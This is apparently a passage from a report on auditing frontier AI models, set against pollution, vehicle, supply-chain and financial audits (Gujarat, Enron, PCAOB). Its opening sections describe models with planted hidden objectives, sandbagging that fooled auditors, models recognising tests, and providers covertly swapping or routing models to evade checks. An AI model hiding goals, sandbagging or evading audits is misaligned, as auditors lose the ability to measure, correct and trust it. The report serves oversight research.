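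**Fine-tuning** can bring out behavior as well as ability. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that exposed the hidden behavior in all seven AuditBench models used to validate it. The researchersselected those seven from 13 because they showed their behavior clearly and much more often than an ordinary model, so the perfect score comes from favorable cases.

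**Training data** probably helped in the hidden-objective game because the researchers had planted the aim through documents that a search could find. An aim that emerged by accident might have no such documents behind it. Data can still point auditors to possible causes, such as a model's answers all being rated by people from one country.

**Company documents** help auditors build more realistic tests. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Its score on a measure of how well test transcripts pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models' cheating rate did not change significantly, so in this case the less realistic tests had not been misleading about cheating.

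### The argument against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) made the general case against relying on queries alone before any of these games were run. As with backdoors, no finite number of queries can rule out every failure unless the auditor adds assumptions about how the system works. The auditor also picks the queries, so the results reflect the auditor's blind spots. And a developer who knows the tests can fix the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

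An auditor with a model's weights can compute gradients, which show how a small change to an input would change the output, and use them instead of guesswork to search for inputs that make the model fail. Attackers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, using open models whose weights anyone could download, and then found that the attacks also worked on the closed models. An auditor with the weights can also alter the model's internal activity directly, which can expose failures that are hard to trigger with text prompts.

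Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. With outputs alone, an auditor can only collect cases in which it doesn't. With access to the internals, the auditor can test whether a classifier can predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If no classifier can, the model probably has nothing to tailor its answers to. But a classifier may also fail because it is a poor one. The probes in the sandbagging game had the opposite problem when they responded to double negatives.

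The usual objection to deeper access is that it could leak trade secrets or the model itself, and a leaked model could help criminals. Google went further in 2021 while lobbying the European Union on its AI Act, arguing that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as checking its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. It also doesn't address hidden aims, which come from a model's training and are stored in its weights, not its source code.

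*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access more carefully, as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests examine the actual system, work on any type of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. But the paper also says that their results are guaranteed to reflect how a system behaves in practice, a claim that is hard to defend now that models recognize tests.

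Casper and colleagues propose reducing the risk of leaks with an interface that would let auditors run white-box methods without being able to copy the weights. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one, or work inside the developer's offices, much as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. Confidentiality contracts would address the remaining risk, as they do in financial auditing. Designing the interface is still an open research problem, because some combinations of internal data would let an outsider reconstruct the weights.

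Both sides had a stake in the question, since Google was lobbying and three of Casper's co-authors worked for Apollo Research, an auditor. Having auditors work on-site seems to address most of the worry about stolen weights. It protects trade secrets less well, because an auditor who has learned a training method can't forget it. But as Casper and colleagues note, developers already face a similar risk whenever a competitor hires one of their researchers.

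### Whether the tested model is the one in use

Even a deep audit is weak evidence about a product if the company later serves a different model. The company might release a new version, compress the model to save money or send some requests to a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an outsider could detect such changes.

The outsider mostly could not detect the substitution. Someone who asks a model what it is can learn at best its family name, and a hidden instruction can change the answer. In earlier work, classifiers had told unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy, but this fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, when the substitute was a compressed copy of the same model. Benchmark scores hardly differed either, with Llama 3 70B scoring 78.2% on one general-knowledge test and its compressed copy 77.8%. A statistical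 comparison of outputs did no better than chance when the provider used the substitute for only 20% of the answers. A provider could also recognize well-known test questions and send just those to the genuine model.

The strongest software method compares the probabilities that the model assigned to each word with those from a copy of the genuine model. But providers can withhold the probabilities, and an auditor with only black-box access to a frontier model has no such copy.

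Newer detectors do better on crude swaps. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes one that flagged 78% of swaps to a different base model. When honest providers changed settings, it flagged only 8% of slight changes to temperature, which controls randomness, but 61% of changes to how much reasoning effort the model used. Providers rarely document such settings (*API-TAIL*, 2026), so a detector can mistake an honest change for a swap.

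### Cryptographic proof and secure hardware

Cryptography offers a way around this guesswork. The developer first publishes a *commitment* to the weights, a short string of characters made by running the weights file through a hash function. Changing a single weight would change the string, and nobody can feasibly make a second file that produces the same one. The string doesn't reveal the weights, but it also doesn't show that the file produced a particular test score, so someone has to show that separately.

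One way is to run the test in *attested secure hardware*, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works like this:

1. The sealed area starts up with published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, of which software is running and which key belongs to it.
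2. The developer and the auditor check the statement. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test questions and code. Neither sees the other's material.
3. The sealed area decrypts both, computes their hashes, runs the test and releases a single overall result.
4. The chip signs a record that links the hashes of the model and the test to the result, and the record goes into a public log.
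5. When a customer later uses the model, another sealed area checks that the loaded weights match the logged hash. If they don't, it refuses to run.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors (CPUs) because the secure platform did not support the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run such models. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, which is 2.2 times the $2.61 on a similar CPU without the sealed area and about 48 times the $0.12 on a GPU. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 for the GPU comparison, but its prices yield that figure only when the CPU without the sealed area is compared with the GPU. The prototype was also about 100 times slower than the GPU.

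Most of that penalty comes from the conventional processor, not from the security. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia H100, a GPU with a secure mode. With 64 simultaneous requests, the secure mode reduced throughput by less than 3%. Secure hardware therefore looks practical, at least for a model that fits on one chip. But a frontier model needs several GPUs, and the secure mode did not extend across them when Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025.

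The alternative is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs or relying on a chip maker. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024), the developer translates the model into a long list of arithmetic constraints and generates one key for making proofs and another for checking them. The developer then runs the test as usual and, for each answer, produces a proof that a model whose weights match the published hash gave that answer to that question. Anyone with the checking key can verify the proofs and add up the score.

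Producing a proof takes far longer than checking one. For a toy language model with 250,000 parameters, one proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and needed a 219-gigabyte key, while checking it took under three seconds. A language model needs a separate proof for every token it writes. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 25 years per token on the same setup. This estimate is crude and uses 2024 figures, but in 2025 Schnabl and colleagues still described the method as orders of magnitude slower than theirs.

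South and colleagues suggest reducing the burden by proving only the answers that someone challenges. Suppose a provider swaps models on 20% of requests, which was enough to defeat the statistical test. If customers challenge 14 answers at random, the chance that at least one came from a swapped model is 1 − 0.8^14, or about 96%. This works because a challenge comes after the answer, when it is too late to send the request to the genuine model.

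### What the proofs leave open

If a model sandbags, a valid proof will correctly show that the committed weights produced the low score, but the score will still understate what the model can do. South and colleagues accept that a proof is only as useful as the evaluation behind it.

Commitments are also hard to combine with good elicitation, because the best ability tests train the model further or remove its safeguards, and both usually change the weights and therefore the hash. Schnabl and colleagues partly solve this with secure hardware that can sign a record that one model was made from another by a stated process. Their prototype used compression as the process. The record proves which model the compressed one came from, but not that the two behave the same. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model.

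Secure hardware moves trust from the developer to the chip maker, and researchers keep finding ways to attack such chips. The hash of the weights also leaves out the filters, instructions and tools around the model, which can affect its safety as much as the weights do. A developer could include them in the signed software too, but would then need a new record for every change.

None of these methods can show that a company has no other model, either. A developer could prove that every customer gets the audited weights while its own staff use a stronger version that no auditor has tested. To find that version, an auditor would need the company's computing records and employees willing to explain them.

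## The Gujarat pollution audits and the effect of who pays the auditor

An auditor with full access to a company may still keep quiet about what it finds if the company can replace it with a more agreeable one. Too few audits of AI developers have been done to measure how often this happens, but economists have measured it among auditors of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed the way about half of 473 factories got their auditors, then had other people remeasure the pollution. Under the ordinary system, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a factory to be within the legal limit. The changes cut that share by about 80%.

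### A market in favorable reports

The audits came out of a lawsuit that farmers filed against the state government in 1995 over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The Gujarat High Court ordered heavily polluting factories to undergo private audits, on top of inspections by the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An auditing firm visited each factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a yearly report to the factory and the board.

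Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. When the researchers arrived, Gujarat already had accreditation, rotation and penalties for auditors, at least on paper. Each four-person team needed specified science degrees and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor for an inaccurate report and void its reports on other factories.

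Auditors and factory owners said a report could cost as little as $200–300. The average factory paid about $480, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly $800. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. The state pollution board distrusted the reports and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Factory owners went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board ignored the reports, but they lost.

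### What the experiment changed

The 473 factories were in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For the audits of 2009 and 2010, 233 of them came under a new system and 240 stayed with the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

1. The researchers drew each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the result. A reputation for leniency no longer won an auditor any clients.
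2. Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 per factory from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. The pool held money raised for the study, so factories did not pay for their own audits.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, at the same spots and with the same methods, typically about ten days after the auditor.
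4. In the second year only, pay depended on accuracy. The researchers scored auditors on the gap between their readings and the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per factory, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

Late in the second year, the engineering colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors.

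The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of that limit, but only 19% were in that range in the repeat readings. Auditors reported 7% of factories above the limit, compared with 59% in the repeat readings. If factories had adjusted their equipment to just meet the limit, the repeat readings would have shown the same cluster below it. Some factories were much cleaner than their auditors reported, probably because auditors who skipped the measurement wrote down a number that looked safe.

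Under the new system, the share of audit readings just below the limit fell to 39%. In the repeat readings, it was 14%, so auditors were still misreporting some results. Across all pollutants, the gap between the reported and actual shares of compliant readings shrank from 29 percentage points to about five.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system, a cut that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, which fits the way the board punished violations. When the board acted on a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities over 70% of the time, compared with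 less than 10% for readings under 1.5 times the limit. The average effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate.

### Which changes mattered

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. It included too few factories to test them separately, and the researchers compared false reports under the two systems only after all four changes were in place. The 80% figure therefore reflects all four changes together, including the accuracy bonus.

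But the experiment does show that the new system didn't simply attract better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 auditing firms worked under both systems at once. Over the two years, readings from the same firm were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories under the new system than at factories under the old one. A stricter comparison, using the repeat readings, found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

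The evidence is weaker for two of the parts, the accuracy bonus and the re-measurements. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, while reports under the old system stayed flat. The bonus is the obvious explanation, but the researchers had also shown auditors how their first-year readings scored, and that feedback alone might have made them more careful. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors became more accurate at old-system factories after someone re-measured the pollution at one of their clients there.

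Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or pass some of it back to the factory. Checks alone would do little if factories still chose their auditors, because lenient auditors would win repeat business. An auditor assigned at random but paid $480 could not afford to take the readings.

Gujarat adopted only part of the package. The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but the court did not agree until 2015. Software then began assigning auditors at random across the state, and factories paid a set fee. 3ie found that, as of 2019, the board still had nobody repeating measurements on site, and officials were checking the reports themselves. 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the delay. The experiment never tested this reduced version, and the reasoning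 above suggests it would work less well than the full package.

Other Indian states studied the scheme, but Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted widely on it and changed nothing. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that provide for random assignment, but they leave audit fees to later guidelines and also refer to audits for which a company chooses its own auditor. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system will still need pooled fees and repeat audits. A government copying the Gujarat model is likely to drop repeat measurements first, because they cost money every year and antagonize auditors, whereas random assignment is relatively cheap once the software exists.

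### Car inspections and supply-chain audits

New York State set the price of vehicle emissions tests but let drivers choose who tested their cars. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests from 2007 to 2010 at 11,423 private facilities. The fee was about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so facilities couldn't compete on price. Most of them also repaired cars, and future repairs were worth far more than the test fee, much as consulting work could be worth more to an accounting firm than the audit. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same facility the next year.

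Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of 0.07–0.09 percentage points in the share of cars that passed. Because only 7% of cars failed, this means roughly one in 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The first competitor probably had about three times that effect. New facilities, which had few established customers and often closed within two years, responded more strongly to competition than older ones.

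The study was not an experiment, and Bennett and colleagues say they cannot definitively call the effect causal. But two comparisons make leniency the most likely explanation. Facilities that tested only their own organization's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not pass more cars when more testing facilities were nearby. Competition raised pass rates for model year 1996–2000 cars, whose tests mechanics could more easily rig by clearing fault codes, but had almost no effect on newer cars, which faced a stricter rule.

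New York also made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks on its testers in 2010, and 66 facilities lost their licenses. Apparently a fixed fee and some enforcement do not remove the pressure to be lenient while customers can go elsewhere. This supports the argument from Gujarat that random assignment was essential to the package.

Who pays the auditor can affect the findings even when the audited company has less control over the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one auditing company. The brands that bought the factories' goods nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. When the factory or its agent paid, auditors reported 8% fewer violations than when the brand paid, or about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. The analysis compared audits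 of the same factory, so fixed differences between factories don't explain the gap.

Who paid was not random, although interviews gave the researchers no sign that brands made the worse factories pay. Nobody repeated the inspections, so the study shows a difference in reporting but not how many violations each audit missed. The 8% difference in violation counts is also not comparable with the 80% cut in false readings in Gujarat. Still, a modest effect makes sense in the factory audits, because the brand wanted to know about problems and the factory could not easily look for a more lenient auditor.

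Short and colleagues also found that audit teams reported 4% fewer violations when they included someone who had audited the factory before. Teams reported about 2% more violations for each extra training course their best-trained member had taken.

### What carries over to frontier AI

The Gujarat reforms made auditors more willing to report what they could already measure. Independent payment helps when an auditor finds a problem, or could easily find one, but has a reason not to report it. In the sandbagging game, the blue team had no client to please and still recommended the wrong model, so changing who paid it would not have helped.

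Of the four changes, a central pool is probably the easiest to copy, since it needs no agreed measure of safety. Developers could pay into a fund that an outside body controls. Setting the fee is harder. The researchers in Gujarat could add up the laboratory charges for a fixed list of pollutants, but eliciting an AI model's capabilities has no natural end point. A flat fee would reward an AI auditor for stopping early, so the contract would have to specify a minimum amount of expert time and computing.

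Random assignment works less well with few participants. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the first year of the experiment, while six AI companies signed the White House accord and only a handful of bodies can audit them. If auditors were drawn from a pool of three, a developer could stay friendly with all three, and some might lack the right expertise. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as it would with a frontier developer. The supply-chain study suggests that familiarity can weaken audits, but fixing the assignment for several years would still prevent the developer from dismissing a strict auditor.

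Repeating the measurements is the hardest part of the Gujarat design to apply to AI. In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same chimney a few days later and compare the result with the legal limit. A second audit of the biological-weapons claim would need another team of scarce specialists, and there is no agreed limit to compare its findings with. An outside body could still rerun a sample of the recorded prompts, regrade some answers and check the logs to confirm that the tests took place. Those checks would catch invented results, which auditors apparently produced in Gujarat, but would miss a test that was run honestly but was too weak.

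An accuracy bonus could even do harm if it depended on agreement with a second team, because two teams that both failed to draw out a dangerous ability would both earn it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which whoever hires the auditor secretly changes the thing being monitored and sees whether the auditor reports the change. AI researchers already build models with planted hidden behaviors, and an accrediting body could use them to test auditors. These models would test skill better than honesty, because passing one off as a real product would require the developer's help, and the developer could warn the auditor.

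The New York results also bear on how governments should relieve the shortage of AI auditors. Approving more auditors could make audits less strict if developers still choose their own, since each new auditor gives them another chance to find a lenient one. New auditors may also be under the most pressure to please developers. AI evaluations resemble the tests for older cars more than those for newer ones, because testers have a great deal of discretion over which prompts to try and when to stop. Keeping the number of auditors small is risky too, since an auditor with only six possible clients can hardly afford to lose one. Assigning auditors to developers would let the number of auditors grow without adding to the pressure to please.

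Finally, the dirtiest factories cleaned up because the board could punish them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities at about 10% of the factories in the study that submitted audits. No US agency is required to act on the results of frontier model tests, even when the government runs them, so a more honest private audit might change what outsiders know about a model without changing what its developer does.

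## Enron, Arthur Andersen and the regulation of financial auditors

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved years of misleading accounts at Enron, a Texas energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001. One might expect a firm that large to put its reputation before pleasing any one client, more so than the small auditors in Gujarat, which earned a few hundred dollars per report. Congress responded to Enron's collapse with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which gave the auditors of US-listed companies a dedicated supervisor.

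### What Andersen earned and what it approved

Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, including $27 million for consulting, according to Wall Street Journal figures in The Globalist's *Enron Engulfs America*. Andersen also did much of Enron's internal auditing. A U.S. Senate investigation found that the board's audit committee was reassured by this "integrated audit", in which one firm helped design complex transactions and then certified the accounts that reported them.

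Andersen billed about $1.3 million for work on the Raptors, entities that kept losses out of Enron's accounts. The Raptors promised to cover any losses on investments Enron held, but their wealth came largely from Enron stock, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. When Enron closed them in 2001, it recorded a $710 million loss in earnings and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholder equity. A partnership run by Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, was behind the Raptors. Fastow told directors he had made $45 million from two such partnerships.

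Andersen had seen warning signs. In 1997 it proposed corrections worth nearly half of Enron's net income that year, then let Enron leave them out as "immaterial". In February 2001 its partners met to discuss Fastow's conflict of interest (Fox News, 2015) and decided to keep Enron as a client. An internal e-mail described by CNNMoney (2002) listed $100 million in possible fees as a primary consideration. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, denied that fees had compromised the firm's independence.

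The next month, Andersen removed Carl Bass from his oversight role at Enron at the company's request. Bass, a senior partner, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Demetrios Logothetis, who now chairs the US audit regulator, said in a June 2026 speech that many observers had concluded that even when people at Andersen knew the right answer, the firm had no reliable way to make it prevail (*PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*).

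### How the firm collapsed

On October 16, 2001, Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) opened an inquiry. Andersen's staff then destroyed thousands of documents and e-mails. Prosecutors charged the firm with obstructing justice, and clients began to leave before the trial. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen, and it gave up its licenses to audit public companies. About 28,000 Andersen employees lost their jobs, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*.

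The Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions had not properly required proof that the firm knew it was doing wrong. By then Andersen's practice was already gone. The criminal case that put the firm out of business was about shredding documents, so it never decided whether Andersen's audits were adequate.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

The law's main provisions correspond closely to what went wrong at Enron.

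| Weakness | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| The profession largely policed itself. | Firms that audit US-listed companies must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards, inspects firms and can fine or bar them. |
| Andersen earned more from consulting than from auditing. | Auditors may not do bookkeeping, valuations, internal auditing or certain other work for companies they audit. The client's audit committee must approve most other services. |
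| Auditors and clients grew close. | The lead partner and the reviewing partner must leave the audit after five years. A company whose top finance executive recently worked on its audit must wait a year before using that audit firm. |
| Managers had influence over the auditor. | An audit committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor. |
| Controls on Fastow's deals existed but worked badly. | Managers must assess the company's controls over financial reporting, and at larger companies the auditor must test them too. |
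| Andersen destroyed records. | Auditors must keep their working papers for seven years. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation can bring 20 years in prison. |

Under the law, companies still pay their own auditors, but independent directors, not the managers who prepare the accounts, now choose the auditor. This change helps only if the directors use their independence. Enron already had an audit committee, but its chairman rarely contacted Andersen outside official meetings, and none of the members Senate staff interviewed had ever telephoned the firm. The rotation rule applies only to partners, so the firm can keep the same client indefinitely.

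PCAOB inspections are the closest counterpart to the repeat measurements in Gujarat. The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and smaller ones at least once every three years. Public companies and broker-dealers fund it through a compulsory fee, so it does not need to win business from the firms it inspects.

### What the inspections find

The board's usual measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The rates for 2020–2024 below come from two Thomson Reuters articles, *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025) and the later *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). The Big Four are Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY), KPMG and PwC.

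| Inspection year | All inspected firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |
| 2025 | 13% (six largest firms only) | 8% |

Two decades after Sarbanes-Oxley, inspectors were finding inadequate evidence in a quarter of the Big Four audits they examined. This rate can't be applied to audits in general because inspectors choose most files by risk, as Ho and Flook (2026) point out in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. A deficient audit also does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong.

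The Big Four's fall to 8% may not be a real improvement. George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's Office of General Counsel, questions it in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). The recent trend pointed to 14–17%. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5% in a single year, which the firm attributes to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Kramer puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's overall drop at 1 in 14,000, but that calculation doesn't show whether audits improved, inspections became easier or the selection of files changed.

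Audit firms can contest draft findings before publication. The four reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas all four had the same date a year earlier. Kramer suspects that the board removed some findings after objections, but he acknowledges that he is speculating, and outsiders cannot check because the law keeps the inspection process confidential. The PCAOB's chairman, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY, and neither agency has said whether the three stayed out of decisions about the firm.

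### Whether inspection improves audits

Some of the best evidence on the effect of PCAOB inspections comes from countries that blocked them. Foreign companies listed in the United States often use auditors from their home country, and for years China and several European governments did not allow the board to inspect those auditors. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls more often. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The two groups had not differed in these ways before inspections began. However, governments did not block inspections at random, and all three outcomes are indirect signs of audit quality.

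*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), by Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett, compares companies already under the new inspection system with others not yet under it. This was possible because inspections started at different times for different auditors, and companies' financial years end in different months. Investors reacted more strongly to earnings news once inspections had begun, presumably because they trusted the figures more. That trust is valuable, but it doesn't prove that the figures had become more accurate.

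Inspection also changed who audited companies. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small auditors had left the market after Sarbanes-Oxley, and that these tended to be worse than the ones that stayed. These studies are fairly good evidence that inspection helps. Losing weak auditors does little harm when hundreds of others remain, but an AI regulator that drove out two of the current handful might leave some developers without an auditor.

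### The PCAOB in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC, which appoints the board and approves its budget, has since replaced all but one of the members then on the board. It also cut the 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362 million, and the chair's pay by 52%, CFO Dive reported. The board has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, pending SEC approval, according to Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*.

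The board still has its legal powers to inspect and punish, but it is changing how it uses them. In June 2026 it proposed dropping a rule that would require the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August it announced plans to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn's (2026) *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*.

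Logothetis also wants inspections to focus on each firm's quality control system and to review individual audits mainly to test how that system works. Bass's removal is a good argument for this, because a review of a few finished files might never have revealed it. But Sarbanes-Oxley keeps criticism of a firm's quality control secret if the firm fixes the problem within a year. Logothetis says he does not intend to make reports less transparent, but focusing inspections on such criticism could easily have that effect.

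The PCAOB's difficulties qualify the case for giving AI auditors a similar supervisor. Congress set it up outside the ordinary civil service with its own funding, yet a new administration could change its leadership, budget and priorities without amending the law. CAISI has less protection and far less money. The PCAOB spends more than 20 times as much just on overseeing auditors and their standards.

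### Who can sue an auditor

Lawsuits might discipline auditors even when the regulator is weak, but US law limits them. The classic case is *Ultramares v. Touche*, which New York's highest court decided in 1931. An accounting firm had certified the balance sheet of an insolvent rubber importer, and a lender that relied on the certificate lost its money. Judge Benjamin Cardozo would not let the lender sue for ordinary negligence, though he let it pursue a claim for fraud. He feared that one careless mistake could expose auditors to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Many states have since let certain third parties sue for negligence, usually those the auditor knew would rely on its work.

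What investors have to prove under federal law depends on how they bought their shares. Buyers in a new offering have the easier route, under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. They must show that the audited accounts contained a material error, and the auditor then has to prove that it investigated reasonably. People who bought on the open market usually sue under the SEC's Rule 10b-5 and must prove all of the following:

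- The auditor made a materially false statement.
- It knew the statement was false or was extremely reckless about it.
- Investors relied on the statement, directly or through the market price.
- The falsehood caused their loss.

The Supreme Court ruled in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) that negligence is not enough for investors to win a securities fraud claim under Rule 10b-5. Since 1995, investors have also had to state specific facts that strongly suggest intent or recklessness before they can demand the auditor's documents. This is difficult because the best evidence is often in those documents. An auditor that did not knowingly break the law generally pays only its own share of the damages.

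Auditors are less exposed to investor lawsuits for helping a client commit fraud than for signing its accounts. In *Central Bank of Denver* (1994), the Supreme Court held that private investors cannot sue anyone for aiding and abetting securities fraud under the provision behind Rule 10b-5, although the SEC can. In *Stoneridge* (2008), it also barred most investor claims against companies that took part in a deceptive scheme but made no statement on which investors relied. Under these rulings, investors can sue a firm in Andersen's position over its signed opinion but would struggle to sue it for helping design the Raptors.

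Large payouts did not make Andersen cautious enough either. Within a few years of Enron's collapse, before or after, it settled lawsuits over its work for Waste Management, Sunbeam and Colonial Realty for a total of $420 million. The whole firm pays for such settlements years after the audit, while the partner who keeps a valuable client benefits immediately.

Andersen's collapse also made it harder to punish the firms that remained. The Big Four firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market's value. A large company may find that one of the four already audits it and another does consulting work that disqualifies it, leaving two candidates. If another firm closed, many companies would struggle to find an auditor. When prosecutors pursued KPMG over illegal tax shelters in 2005, they accepted $456 million and a promise of reform instead of taking the firm to trial. Many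 observers thought the prosecutors wanted to avoid another collapse like Andersen's. AI auditing starts out about as concentrated, so a threat to disqualify an auditor may have little effect unless another is ready to take over its clients.

Cardozo's rule in *Ultramares* covers only financial losses, and courts have generally been more willing to let strangers sue when carelessness causes physical injury. Victims of a biological attack might therefore have a stronger negligence claim against an AI auditor than investors have against a financial one. But their losses could far exceed what a small nonprofit auditor or its insurer could pay. Liability beyond that amount would not compensate victims further or make the auditor more careful. Proposals for verifier immunity respond to this exposure.

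### How far the comparison with AI holds

Financial auditors have advantages that AI auditors lack. US companies report under a common set of accounting rules, and auditors follow common standards for checking the results. An auditor who doubts that a client has $10 million in cash can write to the bank. No outside institution holds a comparable record of what an AI model can do. Financial auditors can also draw on about a century of court decisions on what counts as a careful audit.

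Financial auditors can also ignore small errors. An error is *material* if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and auditors often start from a threshold of about 5% of profit. This lets them test a sample of transactions and still support a conclusion about the whole. Andersen's treatment of Enron's 1997 accounts shows that an auditor can abuse the concept, but critics could still compare the omitted corrections with the reported profit. The biological-weapons claim has no such scale, since a single correct answer from the model may be enough to matter.

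Even with these advantages, financial auditors promise only *reasonable assurance*, which auditing standards define as a high but not absolute level of assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement. Even a properly conducted audit can miss skilled fraud. If a law required AI auditors to guarantee safety, they would have to provide more certainty in a new field than financial auditors offer after a century of practice.

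Audits of internal controls probably transfer best to AI. An auditor who can't determine the limits of a model's abilities can still check whether the required people approved each release, whether anyone overrode a failed test and who could copy the weights. The limits on consulting by auditors also transfer easily. An auditor that designs a developer's safety framework and later judges whether it is adequate is reviewing its own work, as Andersen did with the Raptors. But there are so few specialists that a strict ban could keep a developer from getting both good advice and a good audit.

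Some accountants think Congress is copying only part of their profession's system for AI. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would have a government official license and oversee AI verifiers and let them see unredacted records at any time (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that it lacks records made as events happen and truly independent verification, so oversight begins too late.

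His point about records is the stronger one, because access doesn't help much if nobody wrote down what happened. Companies record transactions as they occur, so an auditor can reconstruct a decision months later without relying on managers' memories. An AI developer would need to record failed tests, changes to safeguards and staff objections as they happen, in a form that nobody could edit undetected. Congress could require such records before the science of testing matures, because keeping them doesn't depend on agreement about how to measure a model's danger.

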